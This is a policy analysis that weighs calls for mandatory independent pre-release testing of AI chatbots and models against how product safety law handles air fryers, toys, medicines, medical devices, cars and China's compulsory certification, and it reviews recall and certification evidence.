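# Testing AI models before release: independent testing duties compared with consumer product safety law

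## The argument for testing AI like other products

Developers of generative AI models usually test them before release, and some also let outside organisations test them under voluntary agreements. Some politicians, doctors and researchers want the law to require an independent safety test that a model must pass before it reaches the public. They often argue that AI developers should have to meet safety rules before release because makers of medicines and electrical goods have to meet them before they sell anything.

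In November 2026, the Observer reported a call in Britain for safety tests on chatbots before release. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025) defines a chatbot as an AI system that people use through natural language rather than computer code. One parliamentarian compared chatbots with medicines, and another compared them with air fryers. The two comparisons lead to different laws, so a legislator convinced by both still has to choose between them. A medicine needs a regulator's permission before anyone may sell it, whereas the maker of an air fryer normally checks the appliance itself and signs a declaration that it meets the rules. Under a medicine-style law, a government body would decide whether to approve each new chatbot. Under an air-fryer-style law, OpenAI or Google would check its own chatbot and declare that it met the rules, and the authorities would step in later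 if it turned out to be dangerous.

In March, according to Church in Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the Bishop of Oxford backed Baroness Kidron's amendments on chatbots and told the House of Lords that profit, not anyone's welfare, was driving the technology. In September, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four developers to give evidence. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions they might face, including whether companies should decide which models need independent testing or whether the law should make pre-release testing mandatory. The committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of safety evidence before release and of independent verification.

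People who compare AI with other tested products do so for different reasons. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute want developers to test language models in the real world before deployment, as drug companies test new medicines in clinical trials, because current tests leave out the complexity of dealing with human users. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, is concerned about conflict of interest, because the companies racing to sell AI also decide whether it is safe, whereas drug companies run their trials under a framework from the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator. *From bans to recalls* (2026), published by the think tank Brookings, proposes pre-market approval for AI companions, the chatbots that people use for company, because a firm that builds a less addictive product loses users to firms that do not. Only a rule that binds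 every competitor would change that. The psychiatrist Allen Frances wants stress tests on every new chatbot model before release, and on existing ones as well. The two testing specialists whom Frances (2026) interviewed call it unconscionable to wait until users come to harm before looking for the dangers.

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues made a broader version of the claim in *Frontier AI Auditing*, arguing that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a developer's own tests or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. When developers give assessors more access, they do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees,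 and they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and the publication of its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose a system more like financial auditing than drug approval. Private auditors would see confidential material, check the company's safety claims against it and publish their conclusions.

The paper's author list includes people from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and from UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies consumer goods. They have first-hand experience of testing, and some of their employers would get more work if the proposal succeeded. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, except in Brundage's case.

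### Hazards, standards and certificates

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as the heating element of an air fryer. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so a well-guarded hazard may carry very little risk. The number of people exposed also matters. If, for example, a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, an occasional user would run almost no risk, but a service handling 100 million conversations a day would give such advice about 100 times a day.

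In product safety terms, a product is safe when its remaining risk is low enough to accept, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticises the UK for having no definition of acceptable harms from AI and no risk thresholds. It argues that the government should make this decision because it answers to Parliament, and that researchers should advise it.

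A standard is a published document that sets out requirements for a product or a method for measuring it. A test is a procedure that measures something, such as how hot the outside of an appliance gets after an hour or how often a chatbot explains how to make a poison. The result becomes a pass or a fail only when someone compares it with a standard or some other written requirement. A certificate is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product met stated requirements, and it covers only those requirements and the version of the product that the body examined. The air fryer sold in a shop is usually the same version that the laboratory tested. But AI systems and the ways people use them change all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

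Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements that apply to it. It matters whether the assessor is the maker (first party), the buyer (second party) or a body independent of both (third party). A developer that tests its own model makes a first-party assessment, and if it then signs for the result, that is self-declaration. A hospital that tries out a model before buying it makes a second-party assessment. Third-party certification requires an outside body to examine the product and issue the certificate.

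A regulator may approve a product based on tests that the applicant ran. Drug trials work this way by Hatheway's own account, with the company conducting them and the regulator supplying the framework. The comparison with medicines therefore supports an independent decision about the evidence more directly than it supports independent testing.

### Model, system and application

People use the word "AI" for several layers of the same technology. A model is the trained core, a very large set of numbers (the parameters) that turns an input into an output. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many applications. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as instructions that steer it, filters that block certain requests, tools like web search, and a box to type in. An application is a system used to do a particular job for particular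 people, such as a symptom checker on a clinic's website. For example, GPT is a family of models, ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on them, and a separate service that marks homework may run on the same models.

A chatbot is a system, so a law on chatbots would cover something different from a law on models. A law on models would also reach products that are not chatbots, but a model's risk depends heavily on its use. One witness before the UK Parliament gave the example of a single language model that writes a poem in one setting and recommends a medical treatment in another, two uses with plainly different risks.

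A model's results when tested alone can differ widely from its results when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Ekanayaka, Tarassenko and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what to do, as if they were facing the illness at home. They randomly assigned participants to use either a chatbot based on a model from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, or any other source they liked. When the researchers tested the models alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Yet the people who used them made no better decisions than those who searched online or relied on their own judgement. Participants often did not know what information the chatbot needed, and its replies often mixed good advice with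 bad.

Those models are now old, and the experiment cannot show how wide the gap is with current ones. The point about method still holds, because a researcher who had tested only the models would have expected the participants to do well. Dr Rebecca Payne made the same point in The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. She said that passing the theory test does not make someone a safe driver, and that medical students have to deal with real patients as well as sit exams.

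Governments can draw opposite lessons from this, and the UK government has chosen to regulate applications of AI. In a November 2025 answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra wrote that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use, where laws on data protection, equality and online safety already apply. A witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the UK Parliament that this coverage has large gaps: very few rules apply to developing, hosting or selling AI outside safety domains such as medicine, and uses such as recruitment and benefits administration have no regulator of their own.

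Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company too, including its information security, its safety decisions and the AI that it runs only internally, since a model can do harm without going on sale. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging one component in isolation and treating the verdict as if it covered the whole.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument for a legal duty to test runs like this:

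1. Dangerous products undergo an independent check before they go on sale.
2. AI models resemble those products in the respects that matter.
3. Tests exist that can show that a model is safe enough.
4. Competent and independent testers are available, or could be.
5. The benefit of testing exceeds its cost and the delay it causes.

If all five premises hold, the law should require independent testing of AI models before release. Only premises 1 and 2 rely on the comparison with other products. Someone could reject both and still favour a testing duty by arguing that the tests work, the testers exist and the benefits justify the burden. Premises 1 and 2 are not enough on their own, because a long record of safe air fryers would not justify a duty to test AI models if nobody knew how to test them.

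Hatheway states premise 1 almost explicitly, saying that companies in other high-stakes industries do not get to evaluate their own risks. "Independent" evaluation can mean that an outside laboratory examines the product or that a regulator reviews evidence the company gathered, so an advocate thinking of medicines is making a different claim from one thinking of kitchen appliances.

Premise 2 needs an account of which respects matter, and Brookings offers one. Software in a medical device is regulated because its maker intends it for medical use. AI companions have no medical purpose, so they escape this regulation, although in Brookings' view they demonstrably damage public health. Brookings would have regulators judge a product by its effects instead of its maker's intentions, which would put companion chatbots among the products that affect health. The Commons committee points out that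 frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, can serve many purposes, unlike a conventional tool, which performs a specific task.

The words "safe enough" in premise 3 presuppose that somebody has set an acceptable level of risk and that a test can show whether a model exceeds it. Frances wants chatbots stress-tested to expose their flaws. Finding flaws is useful, but premise 3 requires showing that the remaining flaws are few or mild enough, which is harder.

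Hatheway supports premise 4 but also worries about it. By Hatheway's figures, private companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profit organisations, with their own computers and funding that does not depend on the industry. Brundage and colleagues expect private auditing firms to do much of the work, and recommend an accreditation programme to formally recognise which firms are fit to do it.

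Premise 5 is already disputed. Opponents say that outside scrutiny will stifle innovation. Hatheway replies that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it on a large scale, and cites a survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 per cent of respondents were wary of AI. That figure does not show whether a testing duty would make people less wary. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, is among the critics of new chatbot laws. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the US states as of August 2026, besides several federal ones, and objects that such proposals rely on age verification and vague definitions of harm, restrict too much and at the very least inconvenience adults. ITIF accepts that child suicides and violent shootings have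 established a clear need for effective rules. It objects to age checks more than to laboratory testing, but anyone who proposes mandatory testing must also show that the rule would prevent enough harm to justify the burden on everybody else.

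## Declaration, certification and approval: three kinds of control before sale

Premise 1, that dangerous products undergo an independent check before they go on sale, is true of only some products. Many others are sold on the manufacturer's assurance alone, and a product that needs an outside examination in one country may not need one in another.

Product laws use three kinds of control before sale. Under self-declaration, the manufacturer decides whether its own product meets the requirements. It may hire a laboratory to help, but nobody outside the company has to agree with its decision. Under third-party certification, an outside body certifies the product. This can be voluntary, but where the law requires it, the manufacturer cannot sell the product without a certificate. Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell the product until a regulator gives permission.

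Real schemes mix these kinds of control, so it helps to ask separately who tests the product and who decides that it can go on sale. The answers are quite different for an air fryer, a toy and a medicine.

### An air fryer in Europe

A company doesn't need anyone's permission to sell a new air fryer in France. Because the appliance runs on mains electricity, it falls under the EU's Low Voltage Directive of 2014, which covers equipment running on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current. Other EU laws cover its electromagnetic interference, the hazardous substances in its parts and the materials that touch food.

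Most of these laws share a pattern set out in *Decision No 768/2008/EC*, the European Union's template for product legislation. Each law in this pattern contains only essential requirements, which describe the result a product must achieve and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. For example, electrical equipment must not produce dangerous temperatures.

The essential requirement does not specify how hot the handle may get. The figures are in harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The main one for household appliances is EN 60335. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means it is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use its own solution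 instead, but it then has to explain in its paperwork how that solution meets the essential requirement.

The company in the example would proceed roughly like this:

1. It analyses the risks, such as burns, electric shock and fire.
2. It tests the appliance against EN 60335, in its own laboratory if it likes. The tests include running the air fryer until its temperatures settle, measuring how much current leaks to the outer surfaces, and checking what happens when a control fails.
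3. It compiles a technical file containing the risk analysis, the drawings, the test reports and a list of the standards it followed.
4. It controls production so that the air fryers leaving the factory match the file.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on every unit.
6. It keeps the declaration and the file for ten years in case an authority asks for them.

The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement. On an air fryer, it shows only that the company claims to have followed the rules and accepts responsibility for that claim. It does not show that a European laboratory has approved the product, though a shopper might assume so.

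The European Union decision relies heavily on the manufacturer because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail, and so is best placed to carry out the assessment. AI developers can make the same argument about their models with some justification. The argument has the same weakness in both cases, because the company best placed to assess the product also benefits most if it passes.

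If the air fryer turns out to be dangerous, the authorities act after it has gone on sale, through market surveillance. Officials check products on the market and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them, even when a product complies with every rule but still puts people at risk. If the only fault is a missing declaration or an incomplete file, they first tell the company to fix it, and restrict or withdraw the product if the company does not.

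Britain kept this system when it left the EU. The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016 use the same voltage limits and self-declaration, with "designated" standards in place of harmonised ones. Manufacturers can use either the British UKCA mark or the CE mark in Great Britain.

### When Europe requires an outside examiner

The air fryer's procedure is Module A, the lightest of the modules from A to H. When EU lawmakers write a product law, they choose among these modules based on the type of product and its risk. Under the European Union decision, they should avoid modules that would be too burdensome for that risk.

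Two variants of the EU's Module A add some supervision. A1 requires a test of one or more specific features on every item, and in A2 a testing body takes samples at random intervals. The manufacturer may choose an outside body for this work or use its own in-house laboratory, if that laboratory is separate from the design and production teams and is accredited as competent and impartial.

A notified body first has a substantial role in Module B, known as type examination. Notified bodies are testing or certification organisations, many of them private companies, that an EU country has designated to assess products under EU law. The manufacturer applies to one of its choice and must declare that it has not made the same application to another, which stops it from trying several at once. The notified body examines the technical file, a specimen, or both. It then issues a certificate for that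 design or refuses one with detailed reasons, and it must tell other notified bodies about refusals.

A design certificate does not guarantee that the factory will build the product properly, so Module B is combined with a further module on production. In Module C, the manufacturer ensures that its output matches the approved type. In Modules D and E, a notified body audits the quality system for production and final inspection respectively, and in Module F it checks the finished products. Module G is for one-off items, which a notified body examines individually. Module H replaces product examination with an audit of the company's whole quality system, from design to final testing. Proposals to audit AI companies as well as their models are closer to Module H than to appliance testing.

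Each product law specifies when a notified body is compulsory. A gas hob needs a type examination by a notified body, while an electric air fryer does not, although both can start a fire. Respirators and most medical devices above the lowest risk class also need a notified body. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), an accountancy institute's note on the Commission's guide to these rules, lists the main goods that carry the CE mark, including machinery, toys, protective equipment, pressure equipment and drones. The mark looks the same on all of them, but the notified body's identification number follows it if the body took part in controlling production, so a shopper can sometimes tell that one was involved.

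Many ordinary products, such as pedal bicycles and candles, have no law of their own and fall under the General Product Safety Regulation 2023/988, which has applied since December 2024. It allows only safe products on the consumer market and requires manufacturers to analyse the risks and keep a technical file. It does not require a CE mark, a declaration of conformity or a notified body. The regulation also applies to products that have their own law, where that law leaves something out. Toy makers, for example, follow its rules on online sales and accident reporting.

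The EU is now revising the framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes a planned overhaul prompted partly by direct online orders from outside the EU. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a fee for market surveillance and centralise enforcement. These changes concern policing more than testing. According to Ashton, a Commission evaluation in 2022 criticised the framework for concentrating on the moment a product first goes on the market, which is awkward for goods that are later repaired or recycled. This focus is likely to be more awkward for software that its maker changes every few weeks.

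### The same air fryer in the United States

The United States has no general system for approving consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent federal agency, enforces safety rules for particular products, such as mattresses and bicycle helmets. If one of these rules applies to a product that is not meant for children, the manufacturer or importer must issue a General Certificate of Conformity.

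Despite its name, this certificate is a self-declaration. According to the CPSC's *General Use Products*, the company must base it on a test of each product or on a "reasonable testing program", and any laboratory may do the testing, including the company's own. The agency has never issued a general regulation defining a reasonable testing programme. Its staff give non-binding advice to aim for a high degree of assurance, put the programme in writing and have senior managers approve it. The certificate does not need a signature. The company has no duty to retest periodically, but the product must comply at all times. A false certificate can bring civil or criminal penalties. Since 8 July 2026, importers of most regulated products have also had to file their certificates electronically with customs.

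The CPSC has no mandatory rule for air fryers, so their makers do not have to issue even this certificate. But companies must tell the CPSC about potentially unsafe products whether or not a specific rule covers them, or face substantial civil penalties. On paper, then, an ordinary air fryer faces less control before sale in the US than in Europe.

In practice, an independent laboratory has often examined the product anyway. Many electrical appliances in American shops carry the mark of UL or one of its competitors. UL is a testing business whose staff helped write the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. An electrical engineer founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were nervous about the new electric wiring. A manufacturer sends samples to UL, which tests them against a published standard and allows the company to use the mark if they pass. UL inspectors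 then make unannounced visits to the factory to check that production has not changed.

No federal law requires an air fryer for home use to be certified, but large retailers often refuse to stock electrical goods without a certification mark, and insurers also consider whether goods have one. Federal workplace rules generally require electrical equipment used at work to be certified by a recognised laboratory, so an employer buying an air fryer for the staff kitchen faces a stricter rule than a family does.

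UL certification is probably the best evidence that independent testing can spread without a general legal duty. But it spread where somebody other than the manufacturer stood to lose money. An insurer pays when a kitchen burns down, and a retailer can be sued. Fire damage is also easy to recognise and price. A private mark for chatbots would need buyers or insurers with a similar reason to insist on it.

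### A toy

American law has a separate rule for children's products, which need independent testing. Congress made this testing compulsory in 2008, the year after companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. The CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* traces the general certificate and the testing requirements for children's products to consecutive paragraphs in the same section of the Consumer Product Safety Act.

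Before selling a plastic toy train with no electronics in the United States, the manufacturer or importer sends samples to a laboratory that the CPSC has accepted for the relevant tests. Reports from laboratories that the CPSC has not accepted do not count. The CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* lists more than 600 accepted laboratories worldwide. Each is accepted only for specific rules, so a company may need more than one laboratory for a single toy. Eurofins' *Mastering US CPSIA Certification for Children's Products*, a guide from a company that sells such tests, gives the main subjects of testing as lead, phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) and the toy safety standard ASTM F963, which covers hazards such as sharp edges and small parts.

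If the train passes, the laboratory sends back its results but does not certify the toy. According to the CPSC's *FAQs Certification and Third Party Testing*, the manufacturer, importer or private labeller issues the Children's Product Certificate and is responsible for it. The American toy rule therefore combines compulsory third-party testing with a declaration by the company. It is not third-party certification in the strict sense, although people often call it that.

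The duty continues after the first sale. Switching to a new paint is a material change, so the manufacturer must have the train, or just the changed part, retested for the rules that the paint could affect, and then issue a new certificate. As long as production continues, the manufacturer must also repeat the tests at least once a year, or every two or three years if it meets extra conditions on its own testing. Certain products need no laboratory test, according to the CPSC, but their makers must still certify them.

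This is the closest thing in American consumer law to the duty that campaigners want for AI. It is workable partly because, when one part of a toy changes, the company can usually tell which test results no longer apply. New paint, for example, does not affect the strength of the wheels. A developer who retrains a model to improve its medical answers has much less reason to assume that its other behaviour has stayed the same.

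In Europe the same train may never be tested by an outside laboratory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the new law on toys, requires the manufacturer to assess every relevant hazard, including choking, flammability and chemicals. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the manufacturer has applied them, the manufacturer uses internal production control, as for the air fryer. If suitable standards do not exist, or the manufacturer has applied them only in part, a notified body must examine the toy and issue a certificate. The certificate must be reviewed whenever the materials, components or manufacturing process change, and at least every five years.

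The regulation will apply in full from 1 August 2030, after a transition that the Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025) gives as 54 months. It will also replace the declaration of conformity with a digital product passport, opened by scanning a code on the toy. Until then, the Toy Safety Directive of 2009 gives manufacturers much the same choice between following standards and going to a notified body.

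The EU requires an outside examiner, called a notified body, when existing standards don't cover a toy, whereas the United States requires outside examination because the user is a child. In Europe, a manufacturer can self-declare a conventional toy with serious hazards as long as a standard deals with those hazards, while a harmless novelty may need a notified body. If lawmakers applied the European rule to AI, most general-purpose models would go to a notified body, because no established set of standards covers everything they can do. The notified body would lack those standards too, so it would have to judge the model directly against broadly worded essential requirements.

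Standards are slow to arrive even for ordinary goods. Ashton reports that the Commission pointed out these delays in its own 2025 evaluation. In June 2026, EU negotiators agreed that the Commission could write substitute rules, called common specifications, without first asking the standards bodies. It could do so only as a last resort, and the power would expire after 48 months.

### Medicines and pacemakers

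The EU template for product laws leaves medicines out altogether, because they have a legal system of their own.

A company with a new medicine begins with laboratory and animal studies. It then needs permission to test the drug on people, which it usually does in three phases. The first trials are small and look for dangerous effects and a suitable dose. Larger trials then examine whether the drug seems to work. The final trials may involve thousands of patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company runs or commissions these trials itself and submits the results to the regulator, with details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture. The regulator's scientists review the evidence, and they can ask for more data or inspect the factory and the trial sites.

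In Britain the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 forbid selling a medicine without an authorisation, with some exceptions. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency may grant one only if the applicant has shown that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Selling without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides and requires "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. In the EU the European Medicines Agency assesses many new drugs and the European Commission grants the authorisation, while national regulators handle others.

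The medicines regulator weighs benefits as well as risks, whereas an air fryer's manufacturer does not have to show that the product cooks well. The regulator also approves a medicine for stated uses in stated patients, which gives the trials something definite to measure. A cancer drug with severe side effects can be approved because the disease is worse, but a hay fever treatment with the same side effects would be rejected. A regulator that used this method for a general-purpose chatbot would have to decide which benefits count, and for whom, before it could weigh the risks against them. The method suits a chatbot sold to treat depression much better than one sold to help with anything.

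After approval, the company must report changes to the product's formula, factory or approved uses, and it needs the regulator's agreement before making the more important changes.

The kind of control a high-risk medical device faces depends on where it is sold. In the United States, a company with a new type of pacemaker normally needs premarket approval from the FDA, which looks for reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. In the EU, the same pacemaker needs third-party certification from a notified body. For the riskiest implants, the notified body may first have to consult a panel of experts, but it still makes the decision itself.

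The FDA requires less of many devices than it does of pacemakers. Many medium-risk devices reach the market after the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Most of the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, need no FDA review before sale. A proposal to regulate AI "like medical devices" could therefore mean any of these levels of control.

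### Cars and China's compulsory mark

The United States does not require an independent crash test before a car is sold, even though a car can kill people outside it as well as its occupants. Federal safety standards set the requirements, and the manufacturer certifies that each car meets them by attaching a label, usually in the driver's door frame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve new models before sale, but it buys some cars already on sale, tests them and can order a recall.

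The EU uses type approval for cars. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one EU country, and a technical service designated by that authority carries out or supervises the tests. If the model passes, the authority grants an approval that is valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity with every car of that type. Without an approval, the owner cannot normally register the car.

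American law is stricter about exhaust emissions. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a new model, but it doesn't need a government certificate for the car's brakes. This difference is hard to explain by which hazard is worse. The two systems were created by different laws passed at different times, and the car industry has adapted to both.

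China relies more on compulsory certification. Its China Compulsory Certification (CCC) mark dates from 2002 and is required for products on a government list, including cars, many household appliances and several kinds of toy. A rice cooker manufacturer, for example, applies to a government-designated certification body. A designated laboratory tests samples, and inspectors visit the factory. If the samples and the factory pass, the body issues a certificate and continues to check the factory. A listed product without the certificate and mark may not leave the factory, enter the country or go on sale.

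The government changes the list as hazards appear. In 2023, amid concern about fires, it added power banks, the portable batteries used to charge phones. It has also relaxed the rules for some lower-risk products on the list, whose manufacturers can now declare conformity themselves. A product not on the list needs no CCC certificate, but it must still meet any compulsory national standards.

The table compares the main cases.

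| Product and place | Who tests | Who decides that it can go on sale | Without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air fryer, EU and UK | The manufacturer, or a laboratory it hires | The manufacturer, by declaration | Authorities can demand a correction, then withdraw the product |
| Air fryer, US | Nobody has to; often UL or a competitor | The manufacturer | Legal to sell, but large retailers may refuse it |
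| Rice cooker, China | A designated laboratory | A designated certification body | Illegal to sell or import |
| Toy train, EU | The manufacturer if standards cover the toy; otherwise a notified body | The manufacturer, with a notified body's certificate where the law requires one | Authorities can demand a correction, then withdraw the toy |
| Toy train, US | A CPSC-accepted laboratory | The manufacturer or importer, on the basis of a pass | Illegal to sell; penalties possible |
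| New medicine, EU, UK and US | The company, through clinical trials | The regulator; in the EU, the Commission for many new drugs | Illegal to sell, with limited exceptions |
| New type of pacemaker, US | The company | The FDA | Illegal to sell |
| New type of pacemaker, EU | The company; a notified body reviews the evidence | The notified body | Illegal to sell |
| Car safety, US | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, by label | Illegal to sell |
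| Car safety, EU | A technical service, or the manufacturer under its supervision | A national approval authority | The owner cannot normally register the car |

### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false as a general statement. Most consumer products, including some dangerous ones, need no independent test before sale in the EU, the UK or the United States. Lawmakers require outside testing only for products or hazards they have listed, such as gas appliances in Europe, children's products in the United States, and rice cookers and power banks in China.

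Products often join these lists after people have come to harm. American toy testing followed the lead paint recalls. Federal law began to require proof of a drug's safety before sale in 1938, a year after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The specialists Frances interviewed object to this order of events, and they may be right. But this pattern means product law offers them fewer precedents than they might expect for testing a new kind of product before the harm is well documented.

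Governments only sometimes require an independent check, when they think a particular hazard is too serious to leave to the manufacturer. An advocate of independent AI testing therefore has to name the hazard and explain why AI should be treated like gas hobs, which need such a check, rather than air fryers, which don't.

The comparison with the air fryer still has some use for the advocate. The air fryer's European manufacturer has to meet binding safety requirements, record how it has met them and hand over the file when an authority asks. A government could place the same duties on AI developers without requiring any outside tests.

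## How well pre-market checks work for ordinary products

It is hard to measure how well pre-market checks work for ordinary products, though people who want AI models tested like other products usually assume that they work. The cleanest method would be to take several hundred new toaster designs, randomly assign half to testing by an outside laboratory, let the makers certify the rest themselves, and compare the number of fires. No country runs its product law this way, so researchers instead count recalls, test goods bought in shops, or compare the years before and after a change in the law. All of these methods leave room for other explanations.

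### Recalls of approved medical devices

FDA approval of high-risk medical devices is one of the strictest checks on any product. In *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) looked for recalls up to July 2025 among 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA had approved between January 2014 and December 2023.

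Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 68 of the devices (35.2%) had a serious recall. Twenty of those 68 had a Class I recall, the FDA's category for the most serious hazards. A recall can consist of new instructions or a software correction, so it does not always take the device away from the patient.

The researchers call for more monitoring after sale, partly because of timing. The main trials behind each approval, called pivotal studies, had a median length of 6 to 9 months, too short to catch a fault that takes two years to appear. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Many more patients also use a device after approval than during the trial, so rare faults have more chances to occur. The researchers want health systems to record a unique identifier for each device, which would make problems easier to trace.

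They also found that, with a few exceptions, little of what the FDA knew at approval was associated with later recalls. Serious recalls affected 46.7% of life-supporting or life-sustaining devices and 30.1% of the others. Class I recalls varied with trial design, affecting 33.3% of devices tested on a single group of patients with no comparison group and 6.3% of those tested against a comparison group treated at the same time.

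The Class I group had only 20 devices, though, so the study could easily have missed other warning signs. The causes of 71.7% of the recalls predated the sale, and most often lay in the design or selection of the device. Those faults may well have been present during the FDA's review, which is as much a reason to improve reviews as to improve monitoring.

The 35% figure is also not the failure rate of the approval system as a whole. The main benefit of approval is the dangerous devices that the FDA turns down, or that companies redesign or abandon because they expect a refusal. The study could not count these because they never appear in a recall database.

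Some of the evidence behind approvals is weak. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* covers 88 therapeutic devices that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2023. Only 33 had pivotal studies in which every comparison used patients treated over the same period. For 52, at least one main analysis relied on past patients or a preset target. Weak evidence may matter for AI products too. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised, and found more recalls among those with no information on supporting clinical studies. The missing trial may not be the cause, because a company that skips it may also be less careful in other ways.

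Companies also change devices after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 approved devices through 10,766 later supplements, or about 29 per device. Supplements are the applications that companies file for changes to a device, its label or its uses. Devices with more supplements had more recalls, although complicated devices might have more of both.

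### The selection problem

Devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale can reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a lighter route than full FDA approval. If full approval works better, devices cleared through 510(k) should have more recalls, and at first sight they do. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024), 157 heart devices had Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, and 71% of them had come through 510(k).

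But most devices take that route, so it would account for most recalls even if its devices were safer. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed all the devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, whether or not they were recalled, to the end of 2019.

| Route | Devices | With any recall | With a Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full premarket approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |
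| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |

After adjusting for how long each device had been on sale, Dubin and colleagues found that fully approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of the others and 7.3 times the rate of Class I recalls. They had set out to test the hypothesis that fully approved devices were recalled less often.

The FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and more often requires studies of them after sale, which uncover more faults. Comparing these devices with others therefore makes full approval look worse than it is. This is a selection problem, because products that go through a strict check already differ from those that do not, and the comparison mixes those differences with the effect of the check. When manufacturers choose whether to seek certification, selection probably makes certification look better than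 it is.

All of these studies depend on somebody noticing and reporting the harm. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study which found that the FDA had let some companies submit late, incomplete or inaccurate information, and that the official count had missed at least 12,000 adverse events. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, calls on the FDA in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) to fix limitations in its oversight of recalls. Monitoring products after sale is a sensible way to address the limits of approval, but it currently has large gaps.

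### Certified and self-declared electrical goods

The most striking figures in favour of outside certification come from the companies that sell it. In a letter to the US standards agency, IFIA (2018), then a trade federation of more than 60 testing and certification companies, reported that its 2014 to 2016 survey of small household appliances found safety-critical failures in 17% of self-declared products and less than 1% of certified ones. Safety-critical failures were those with a high risk of fire or permanent injury.

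The letter was part of a lobbying effort by IFIA, which asked the agency to delete a passage describing self-declaration as good for trade. The letter gives no sample sizes. The self-declared appliances came mostly from Europe and the certified ones mostly from the United States, so the comparison is also between two markets with different retailers and liability law.

Selection also makes it hard to compare certified and uncertified goods. A manufacturer that pays for a certificate it does not legally need is likely to be more careful already, or to supply a retailer that demands careful work. Many American retailers insist on certification, and the CPSC reports a high rate of voluntary participation, so the uncertified goods are those the big retailers did not choose.

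Even so, certification probably does prevent some dangerous faults. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 to 1, and certification can force repairs. If an engineer finds an overheating part, the manufacturer has to replace it to get the certificate. No one knows how much of the gap would remain in a fair comparison.

The industry repeated the exercise in Europe in 2022 through the TIC Council, which IFIA had merged into. Its members bought 120 CE-marked products, including chargers, hair dryers, irons and space heaters. Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) reports that 85 products failed to meet the requirements, and 28 of those had faults that could injure someone or damage property. Those 28 were 23% of all the products bought, up from 17% in the previous survey.

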